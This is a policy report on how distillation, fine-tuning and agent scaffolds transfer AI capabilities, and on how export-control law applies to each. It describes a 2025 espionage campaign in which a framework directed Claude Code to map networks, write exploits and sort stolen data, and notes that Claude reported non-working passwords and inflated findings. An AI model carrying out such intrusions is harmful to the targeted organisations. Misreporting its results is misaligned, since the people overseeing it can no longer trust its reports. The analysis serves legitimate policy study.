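The person doing the training is the only party involved in every case, and may be the only one who knows its purpose. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider is also involved, and it can see the data and refuse the job. Although an adapter keeps the results of the later training in a separate file from the developer's weights, no one can tell from that file whether the training taught the model a skill or uncovered one it already had.

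An outsider could try to tell them apart with a control experiment like the one for the rival's student model. An official could download the security firm's base model, have it look for flaws in some practice code, and fine-tune it only on its own successful attempts. If this copy then found nearly as many flaws as the firm's model, the developer of the base model would have supplied most of the ability. The official could train the copy without the firm's help, but would need the firm's cooperation to test its model.

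## Scaffolding: what software around a model adds

The small software company that rents the flaw-finder never changes the model's weights. If its system finds flaws that the bare model misses, the program around the model must be adding something, or the model must have abilities that a single question does not bring out. Tests that change the program but keep the same model can help distinguish these explanations.

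### What a scaffold consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. A scaffold is software that makes this possible by calling the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that describes the job and lists the available actions. The model replies with an action, such as running a test on one part of the code. The scaffold runs the test and puts the result, called an observation, into the next prompt. The loop repeats until the model's reply marks the job as finished or the budget runs out.

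The available actions depend on the tools the programmer has connected. The flaw-finder might get a code search, a debugger and a sealed-off computer for testing an attack.

The scaffold also manages the model's memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a job with thousands of steps produces far more than that. The simplest solution is to delete the oldest messages. A better one, called compaction, is to replace them with a summary, which the model usually writes.

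Some scaffolds use helper agents, which are extra copies of the model with their own prompts and context windows. One copy might plan the work while others each examine a file. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested increasingly complex designs on 30 hacking challenges that had no published solutions. Single agents often took steps that looked sensible individually but followed no overall plan. Teams of agents worked more systematically, particularly when one agent was a planner.

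*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding scaffolds, cites an experiment that measured how much each part of a scaffold helped in fixing software bugs. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, tools by 3.3 and middleware (code that manages communication between the model and its tools) by 2.2. Changing only the model's written instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points.

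### Why it helps to try again

Suppose the flaw-finder has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, and the company has a test that shows whether it succeeded. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts, then

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt, its chance of finding it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 attempts it is 92%. Repeated attempts make the system much more likely to find the flaw, even though the model itself has not improved.

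The calculation depends on the test being reliable. Suppose the company uses a second copy of the model to check answers, and it accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Twenty attempts will on average produce one correct answer and 19 wrong ones, of which the checker accepts 1.9. Only about a third of the accepted reports would then be real.

Extra computing power helps agents most when they can check their own work, for example by running code, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or delayed, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Reliable checks are easier to get in hacking than in most other fields. An experiment with living cells can take days, so repeated attempts probably help an attacker much less in biology.

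The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose 5% is an average across many flaws, and on each attempt the flaw-finder has a 10% chance of finding each flaw in one half of them and no chance of finding the rest. Twenty attempts would then find about 44% of the flaws instead of 64%, and no number of attempts would find more than half.

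*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) shows both the benefit and the limit of scaffolding. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid of coloured squares. Land, an independent researcher, wrote a program that made up to 29 attempts at each puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The program presented the puzzle as text, as a picture or as a programming problem to vary the attempts. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and chose two answers to submit, as the rules allow.

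The system scored 72.9% in the official test, which used puzzles Land had not seen. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest setting, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2, although Land attributes part of the cost to failed requests that his program had to repeat.

In his own run on the public puzzles, the attempts were not independent. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and every attempt failed on the other 14%. If each attempt had even a 10% independent chance of being right, all 29 would fail on only about 5% of the grids. On one puzzle, every model that tried made the same simplifying assumption, and the program stopped early because their answers agreed.

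The system also had to choose among its attempts. The judges picked a right answer for 127 of the 144 grids and pieced together one more from several flawed attempts. Submitting the two most common answers for each grid would have solved about 120, so most of the system's success did not depend on the judges. But they sometimes picked a correct answer that only one attempt had produced, including on a puzzle where 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers.

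### Early estimates

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute it would take to match the gains from several of these techniques. In one system, a model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and submitted the one that a separately trained checker rated highest. This improved its score as much as training with more than 26 times the compute, but cost about 200 times as much to run. An agent called LATS, which tries several approaches and reviews its failed attempts, improved results on short programming problems as much as training with more than 10 times the compute. It cost about 80 times as much to run as a simple prompt.

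The LATS estimate is based on GPT-3.5 with the scaffold beating GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 might have beaten GPT-3.5 if it had used the same scaffold, so the result doesn't show that a scaffold can replace a better model. Gains also varied by task. Davidson and colleagues credit one model, fine-tuned to use tools, with a gain of over 20 in factual questions and arithmetic, but it showed no significant improvement in translation despite having a translation tool. They give no figure for tasks that a model can't attempt on its own, such as directing a robot in chemical experiments.

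### GPT-6 Astra's memory

The clearest recent example of how much a scaffold can matter is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The score reflects how many actions a system needs compared with human players. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports results for the same model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep notes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

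| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

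OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained a similar gap in July. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests of Astra and also found a large effect.

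The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It lets Astra reuse its earlier work, as OpenAI's own products do. This is elicitation, and much of the gain comes from removing a limitation that ordinary users of those products don't face.

The choice of model still mattered more than the choice of scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so 55 points of the difference came from the newer model and the other 37 from the scaffold. But a scaffold can also greatly raise an older model's score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that result for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. Strands makes the scaffold, so its claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's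 results.

### Scaffolds in hacking tests

Scaffolds have had large effects in computer break-ins as well as in games. In August 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen published tests of 18 models. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind the leader, Claude Mythos. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to a scaffold built for attacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

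That conclusion is sound, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A scaffolded Sonnet 5 that matches an unscaffolded Mythos may still be far behind a scaffolded Mythos. The greater worry is that restricting access to Mythos does little to stop somebody who can get similar results from a widely available model.

Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how the security researcher Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos's findings by using a scaffold to manage Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both commercially available. Replicating a finding is easier than making it, since the researcher already knows there is something to find.

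A scaffold also determines how long a model can keep working. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual and used compaction to keep long runs going. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs more than the last, but at these prices a determined attacker could afford several more doublings.

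The newer models made better use of the extra tokens than the older ones. AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied the budget, compaction and the number of submissions in a controlled setup. They found that repeated submissions helped on most kinds of test, while how much larger budgets and outside feedback helped depended on the test. They also found that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do.

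Published scores are hard to use as legal thresholds because they depend on the scaffold and token limit used in the test. AISI acknowledges that a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens artificially lower the success rates in its standard cyber tests. It keeps the limit because without it the models succeed too often for the tests to measure how long a task they can handle. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and models were still making progress at the largest budgets. A regulator who relied on the standard tests could conclude that a model was below a danger threshold when a few hundred dollars' more computing would take it over.

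### Whether better models need scaffolds less

*Cochise* (2026) presents a scaffold for authorised break-in testing and raises the possibility that the scaffold's benefits will be temporary. If models learn to plan and manage their own work, they may no longer need elaborate scaffolds.

Tests of bug fixing mostly support this view. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real faults in published software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for different scaffolds. They ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% with GPT-4o and from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Beyond the Model* (2026) similarly found that the advantage of complex scaffolds over a minimal one shrank as models got stronger.

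But very weak models may also gain little from scaffolding. In another comparison in *Beyond the Model*, a complex scaffold did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to the newer V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with the minimal scaffold. *Beyond the Model* suggests that weak models can't use the complex scaffold reliably and strong ones often don't need it.

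On harder and less familiar work, though, stronger models can gain more from a scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require several steps and the use of tools. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the structured scaffolds, contrary to the author's prediction before the tests that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points in this experiment. It also cites a study in which better models gained less from scaffolds on bug fixing but more on open-ended software projects.

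The most likely explanation is that the gain shrinks on tasks that models have nearly mastered, partly because they have little room to improve, and remains large on tasks at the edge of their ability. A long break-in against a defended network is still among these harder tasks. AISI's finding that newer models benefit more from large budgets supports this explanation.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on what it replaces, and swapping one competent scaffold for another often changes little. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks and found that success rates differed by at most 8 points, even though tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of 40. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no scaffold was consistently best across seven models. It also cites a test in which five scaffolds differed by 4.9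 points with the model fixed, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points with the scaffold fixed.

Even serious scaffolds sometimes give the same model noticeably different scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder bug-fixing test in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial one. But the very large gains, such as Astra's and Sonnet 5's, came from giving a model something it lacked, like a usable memory or hacking tools. Once a free scaffold provides those, passing on a slightly better one usually transfers little extra capability.

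### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented malicious use of a scaffold. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

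The operators had built a framework that divided each attack into smaller jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude. It kept track of what the copies had found, moved the attack from one stage to the next and combined results from different sessions, so work could resume days later without anyone reconstructing earlier progress. It also connected Claude to tools for scanning networks, cracking passwords and controlling a web browser. Most of these were ordinary open-source security tools, and the custom work went mainly into connecting them.

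Claude did the work that required judgment about each target. It mapped the networks, identified weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

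Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The framework could make thousands of requests, at a peak of several per second, but it had no fully reliable automatic way to check Claude's results, so the operators had to check them.

The estimate of 80% to 90% describes who did the work, not how much the framework added. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same operators used Claude without the framework, or used the framework with a weaker model. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the details. Its account suggests that the framework mainly increased the scale and speed of the campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts also found that the coordination and volume of attacks were new, while the tools were unsophisticated. They add that the campaigns observed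 so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

Anthropic concludes that hacking ability increasingly comes from coordinating widely available resources. That fits the tools and the framework, but Claude was not freely available in the same way, because Anthropic could ban the operators' accounts and did so as it found them. After the ban, the operators could still have connected the framework to another model, with results that depended on how good that model was.

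### Does a scaffold transfer capability?

One way to tell whether an ability comes from the model or the scaffold is to keep the scaffold and replace the model. The DeepSeek results suggest that a complex scaffold does little for a model too weak to use it. By this test, memory, planning and repeated attempts mostly draw out abilities a model already has. The same scaffold will therefore help a person with the flaw-finder much more than a person with a mediocre free model.

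Some tools in a scaffold have capabilities of their own. A password cracker works whether a person or a model runs it, and export law already has separate rules for some intrusion tools. A scaffold can also contain an expert's written instructions for a particular kind of attack, which the model may never have learned. Anyone who receives such a tool or set of instructions has received a capability, but it came from the toolmaker or the expert and would have been useful without the scaffold.

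A scaffold that only elicits abilities the model already has isn't necessarily harmless, but its recipient also needs a capable model and can often download or write a scaffold nearly as good. When the recipient can't, the transfer may save months of work, and the people who built the scaffold are best placed to judge how many.

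## How export law treats know-how, services and tools

Export law covers more than physical goods. Governments have restricted blueprints, software, training and advice for decades, because someone who has learned to build a weapon no longer needs to import it. A scaffold or a file of model answers can therefore fall under these laws. But most of the definitions were written before companies sold access to language models, and they fit some of the three routes (distillation, fine-tuning and scaffolding) better than others.

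In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most products with both civilian and military uses. Suppose the rival developer is in China, and a contractor in California collects 500,000 of the flaw-finder's answers and emails them to the rival. Whether the contractor needs a licence depends on what information the answers contain, what it is for and whether it is already public.

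### Is there an item?

The EAR control "items", which are commodities (physical goods), software and technology. Any working programs among the answers are software. The rest counts only if it is technology, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item, or for a few similar activities. Technology can be a drawing, a table or a conversation. Information that doesn't meet this definition is outside the EAR, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

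An answer that explains how to repair a flaw in a particular program probably meets the definition, since software is an item and repair is one of the listed activities. An answer about the French Revolution doesn't, unless everything in the file counts as information for developing the rival's student model. The definition doesn't settle whether it does. The rival wants the file in order to develop the student, but the information has to be "necessary", and the rival could have trained on another model's answers instead.

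It is also unclear whether a model counts as technology. The definition lists "models" as one form that technology can take, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that word back to at least 1996, too early for it to have meant a language model. The law firm adds that technology must be necessary for developing, producing or using some item. The Commerce Department did not identify any such item when it restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026.

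Even if the whole file is technology, the contractor may not need a licence. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List. Anything else subject to the EAR is classed as EAR99 and usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a prohibited use. Most answers about ordinary code would probably be EAR99, so the contractor could send them to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. If the rival were on the Entity List, the BIS list of restricted foreign parties, the contractor would probably need a licence to send them.

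### Which part of the know-how counts

The EAR generally control only the technology "required" to make or use items on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level. In its example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C can get it to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400 or above. Only D and E are "required" technology.

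This could work for AI models if BIS set a performance level. Suppose it controlled any model able to find 40 of the 100 test flaws. In an earlier example, the rival's model found 25 flaws after distillation alone, 30 after reinforcement learning alone and 45 after both. The rival needs both to reach 40, so there would be a good case that the flaw-finder's answers were "required". A weaker developer whose model went from 10 flaws to 20 with the same file would not have reached the controlled level. On this reading, the contractor would need to know a good deal about the recipient's other training to classify the file.

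BIS has never set a level of this kind. Its 2025 rule on model weights used training compute instead, and BIS rescinded that rule in November 2026 without enforcing it. For now, the test mostly applies to answers about other listed items, such as hacking tools and certain laboratory equipment. If 300 of the 500,000 answers contained unpublished instructions for making such an item, the contractor would probably need a licence to send those 300 to China.

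The test is badly suited to distillation. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that permitted answers can make a model better at something hazardous. An official searching a file of such answers for the portion "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled item might find nothing to control. The definition was evidently meant for information that an engineer could read and use, not for training data.

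### What counts as an export

Emailing the file to China is an export, which includes any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the contractor shows controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa in Sacramento, the contractor has legally exported it to Brazil.

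The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form programmers write and read, but not object code, the form a computer runs. Many scaffolds are short programs in source code. Giving a foreign colleague in the United States the source code of a controlled scaffold would therefore be a deemed export, but giving them only a compiled copy would not. Sending either version abroad would be an export.

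A release happens through conversation, writing or an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code. Under that definition, distillation is hard to treat as a release of the teacher's weights. The rival sees the flaw-finder's answers, and its student may learn to write similar ones, but neither learns the flaw-finder's weights. The answers can still release technology if their contents qualify, just as an engineer's email could.

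### Published information

The EAR exclude most technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, putting it in a public library or presenting it at an open conference is enough. The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so.

This exclusion removes a great deal from the controls. A university can post a dataset of model answers, and a programmer can post a scaffold, without an export licence, even if people abroad download them. Openly published weights should qualify too, although there is some doubt if their terms of use limit redistribution. The contractor's private file probably doesn't qualify. The exclusion mentions subscriptions that anyone can buy, but a provider that screens its customers and forbids them to train rival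 models is hardly distributing its answers without restriction.

The security firm made its adapter by fine-tuning an open-weight model, but the adapter is unpublished if the firm keeps it to itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security also treats a modified design as a new item with its own technology. The firm therefore couldn't assume that its adapter was outside the EAR just because the base model was. Even if the EAR applied, the firm would need a licence only if the adapter were on the control list or going to a restricted destination.

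Some published material remains subject to the EAR, including certain encryption software and files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. The firearms rule is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to control dangerous open-weight models, because it covers files that spare the recipient most of the work of making a gun. BIS drafted it narrowly, so it doesn't cover general information about guns.

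### Three opinions about the cloud

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether renting out computing power over the internet was subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2009) answered that it was not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. But the EAR would apply to any non-public software or advice on using the service that the provider sent to customers.

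According to the same reply, when a customer exports data produced on the rented computers, the provider is generally not the exporter. By that reasoning, the flaw-finder's provider would not be responsible for the file that the California contractor sends to China, even though the provider's computers generated every answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists its next reply, dated 11 January 2011, as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" in *Advisory Opinions*. It concerned cloud companies' foreign IT staff, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS relied on its first opinion and concluded that a provider that isn't an exporter doesn't make a deemed export through its foreign administrators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that a person who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology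 is a deemed exporter even if they aren't an ordinary exporter. The objection seems right as a reading of the definition, and it makes the 2011 opinion the weakest of the three.

The last one is closest to an AI company's business. It concerned online stores where customers use an application on the provider's server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software", but added that "there may be export of technology". Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist" view, since a foreign customer can use the application exactly as if they had installed it.

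These opinions only partly settle the question for AI companies. A person in Shanghai who uses the flaw-finder through an API has not received it as software, but the 2014 opinion leaves open whether the answers are technology. The facts behind the 2009 opinion were quite different, because the customers brought their own data and the provider couldn't see which application they ran, whereas the flaw-finder's provider supplies the model that writes the answer. If the answer is a non-public method for making a controlled item, there seems to be little reason to treat it differently because a model wrote it instead of an engineer.

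BIS can also depart from its opinions fairly easily. Under the EAR, companies may not rely on them to determine whether particular items are subject to the rules, and the 2009 letter warns that different facts may lead to different obligations. Even so, Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied widely on all three, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. That month's letter to Anthropic treated API access as a release, contrary to the usual reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS's November rule on rented chips as "a significant exception" to the 2009 opinion.

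The 2009 opinion left in place one control that applies even when no item moves. An American company needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly assist certain weapons work abroad, including work on chemical or biological weapons in any country. The current rules also cover nuclear explosives and some support for foreign military intelligence. A company that is aware of a high probability that its service will assist such work counts as knowing. A provider that discovered that a foreign laboratory was using its model to design a biological weapon would therefore need a licence to continue the service.

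This control suits dangerous AI capabilities better than the tests for items, because it depends on what the recipient is doing rather than on whether an answer counts as technology. Its weakness is the knowledge requirement, since a customer that opens fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says Chinese developers did, will presumably lie about its plans too.

### Fine-tuning a model for a foreign military

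The State Department's arms regulations focus more on assistance. *Defense service*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as of June 2026, defines a defence service to include the "furnishing of assistance (including training)" to foreign persons in designing, making, maintaining or using defence articles, which are weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. Supplying controlled technical data also counts, as does "military training of foreign units and forces" through formal or informal instruction, publications or advice.

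Brown University's *Defense Services* warns staff that even public information, including the results of fundamental research, can form part of a defence service if they use it to train or aid a foreign military unit. An American company that fine-tunes a model for a foreign air force therefore can't assume it is exempt just because the model is free to download.

If the company fine-tunes the model to help crews maintain fighter aircraft or use their missiles, it is almost certainly providing a defence service. The definition covers assistance with the aircraft and the missiles, even if the fine-tuning barely improves the model. Teaching the officers to use the system in combat would probably count as military training. Fine-tuning a model to process the air force's payroll probably would not count as a defence service, because it involves neither a weapon nor instruction in fighting. "Training"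 in the definition means training people, so training a model for a military customer is not in itself military training.

Cyber work is harder to classify. Suppose the company fine-tunes the model to find weaknesses in commercial software, and the air force wants to use it to break into an opponent's network. Commercial software isn't normally a defence article, and the company may give no instruction. But the definition of military training includes "military advice" and "media of all kinds", and a model's recommendation of which computer to attack next is arguably advice. It is unsettled whether that advice comes from the company or from the air force's own use of a tool.

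The law is no clearer when the customer is an intelligence agency. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls help with foreign governments' intelligence activities "a murky area" under the current definition. In July 2024 the State Department proposed a new definition and a more detailed list of military, cyber and intelligence services, some of which it said it did not yet control. The definition in force in June 2026 did not include the change. Some cases are clearer because the fine-tuned model becomes part of a controlled product. The State Department (2026) reaffirmed in August that certain intelligence-analytics software is on the Munitions List, so fine-tuning a model to work inside that software would probably count as assistance with a defence article.

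The defence-service rule regulates the person who does the fine-tuning, so officials don't have to decide whether the new skill came from the base model, the data or the training. Its drawback is that it depends on the customer, so the same adapter made for a foreign bank would not be a defence service.

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also covers technical assistance, but under narrower conditions. It defines such assistance to include advice, training and "any other technical service", in person or online. The provider needs authorisation if the assistance relates to an item on the EU's control list and the authorities have said that the item is or may be intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider that knows of such a use must notify the authorities. Passing on information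 in the public domain is exempt.

A French company that fine-tuned a general language model for an embargoed army might avoid this control, because the assistance has to relate to a listed item and a general language model isn't obviously one. The embargo may still forbid the work. If the company fine-tuned the model to run a hacking system on the EU list, the control would probably apply.

### Selling a hacking scaffold to a foreign agency

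The closest thing in export law to a control on scaffolds came out of concern about spyware. Dozens of countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recounts how they added spyware to their control list in 2013. The list calls it "intrusion software", which roughly means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data, change it, or make a program follow outside instructions.

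The controls cover the systems, equipment and software used to create, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. An attacker's control panel can therefore be controlled even though the code it installs on a victim's phone is not. A scaffold for attacks does much the same job as the control panel, since it is software that directs other software.

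Whether a particular scaffold qualifies depends largely on the words "specially designed", which the Bureau of Industry and Security explains using a garage door opener. A device would count as specially designed for explosives if it had the range and signal coding that blasting equipment usually needs. An opener lacks these features, so it doesn't count, even though somebody could use its signal to set off explosives.

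By the same reasoning, export controls probably cover a scaffold that has a model write attack code, gets the code past a target's defences and then controls the infected machines. A vendor would need a licence, or a licence exception, to sell it to a foreign agency, and the American exception for cybersecurity products is much narrower for government customers in many countries. The controls probably don't cover a scaffold that only reviews source code and reports flaws, even though its reports would help an attacker.

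A framework like the one behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 falls between these. Its open-source tools are published, so most would fall outside the EAR. The custom code that connected them to Claude was unpublished and existed to run attacks, but each piece may have done something ordinary, such as saving results or starting the next job. How BIS would classify the combination is unsettled.

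The "specially designed" test can give odd results for AI because it concerns the properties of the exported product. An attack scaffold could need a licence even if it is connected to a poor model and never produces a working attack, while a general coding assistant connected to the flaw-finder might not need one even if the combination produces dozens.

The vendor could also keep the scaffold on its own server and let the agency log in. Under the 2014 opinion, this would not be an export of software, although the agency would get the same use from it. If the agency belonged to the military intelligence service of a restricted country, the separate control on services could still apply.

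Security researchers objected to the 2013 controls on technology because they could cover ordinary work, such as telling a colleague abroad how an attack exploits a newly discovered flaw. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability".

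These exemptions matter for datasets as well as scaffolds. If the flaw-finder's answers include unpublished, working attacks, the California contractor's file may contain controlled technology for developing intrusion software. A file that only describes flaws is less likely to be controlled. The exemption for disclosure would cover sending each attack to the company that has to repair the software, but not sending all of them to the rival as training data, because the rival isn't going to repair anything.

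The spyware controls have a poor record of containing the trade. The Atlantic Council reports that some countries never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and vendors set up subsidiaries wherever controls were weaker. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel. A company selling agent scaffolds could probably move even more easily, since its product is ordinary code and the customer can supply the model.

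Chinese law may also restrict transfers out of China. In August 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, to its catalogue of restricted technology exports. Those entries could cover some models and the methods for training them. They don't clearly cover general language models, and Chinese developers have since published the weights of many such models.

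## American export controls on AI: weights, access and rented computing

The general definitions in export law fit AI models badly, so the American government has tried controls specific to AI. In January 2025 BIS restricted the weights of the largest closed models. In June 2026 it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and that November it restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent. Only the November restriction is still in force.

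| Measure | Distillation | Fine-tuning | Scaffolding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Not the teacher's answers; the student's weights only above a very high compute threshold | Closed models above the threshold; modest changes to open-weight models exempt | Not covered | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign users of two models | Not of open-weight models | Foreign users of two models | Withdrawn after 18 days |
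| Rule on rented computing, November 2026 | Only through the chips involved | Only through the chips involved | Only through the chips involved | In force |

### A licence to send weights abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled items, as entry 4E091, and required a licence to send them to any other country. If the flaw-finder had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, its provider would have needed a licence to send a copy to a Brazilian company, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal.

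The terms were easier for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies with headquarters in those countries or the United States could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. They could keep the weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. These companies also did not need a licence for each foreign employee who handled the weights. A Brazilian engineer at an American AI company could have worked with the flaw-finder's weights in California, even though sending them to Brazil might have needed a licence.

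BIS wanted to control weights for much the same reason RAND wanted to guard them, which is that a rival can't produce equivalent weights without thousands of advanced chips. BIS was especially worried that after a single leak, anyone could copy the file. It chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures if they became available.

The control also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign company trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to American export rules, the weights became subject to those rules too. BIS considered it impossible to train such a large model without advanced chips, and had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips did not remove the control.

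### How the rule treated modified models

BIS did not control published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It mentioned the benefits to small research groups that study safety and to small companies that build translation software on open-weight models.

People who fine-tuned an open-weight model also got a generous allowance. The weights stayed outside the control as long as the additional training used no more than

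the larger of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of X

where X is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If X were 2 × 10²⁶, the allowance would be 5 × 10²⁵. The security firm that fine-tuned a downloaded model would have been nowhere near this. Even the most compute-hungry recovery in Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments took about a millionth of the smaller allowance.

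For closed models, fine-tuning counted towards the total number of training operations. A developer whose model had used 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations could have exceeded the threshold by fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10²⁴, even if the extra training only changed the model's tone.

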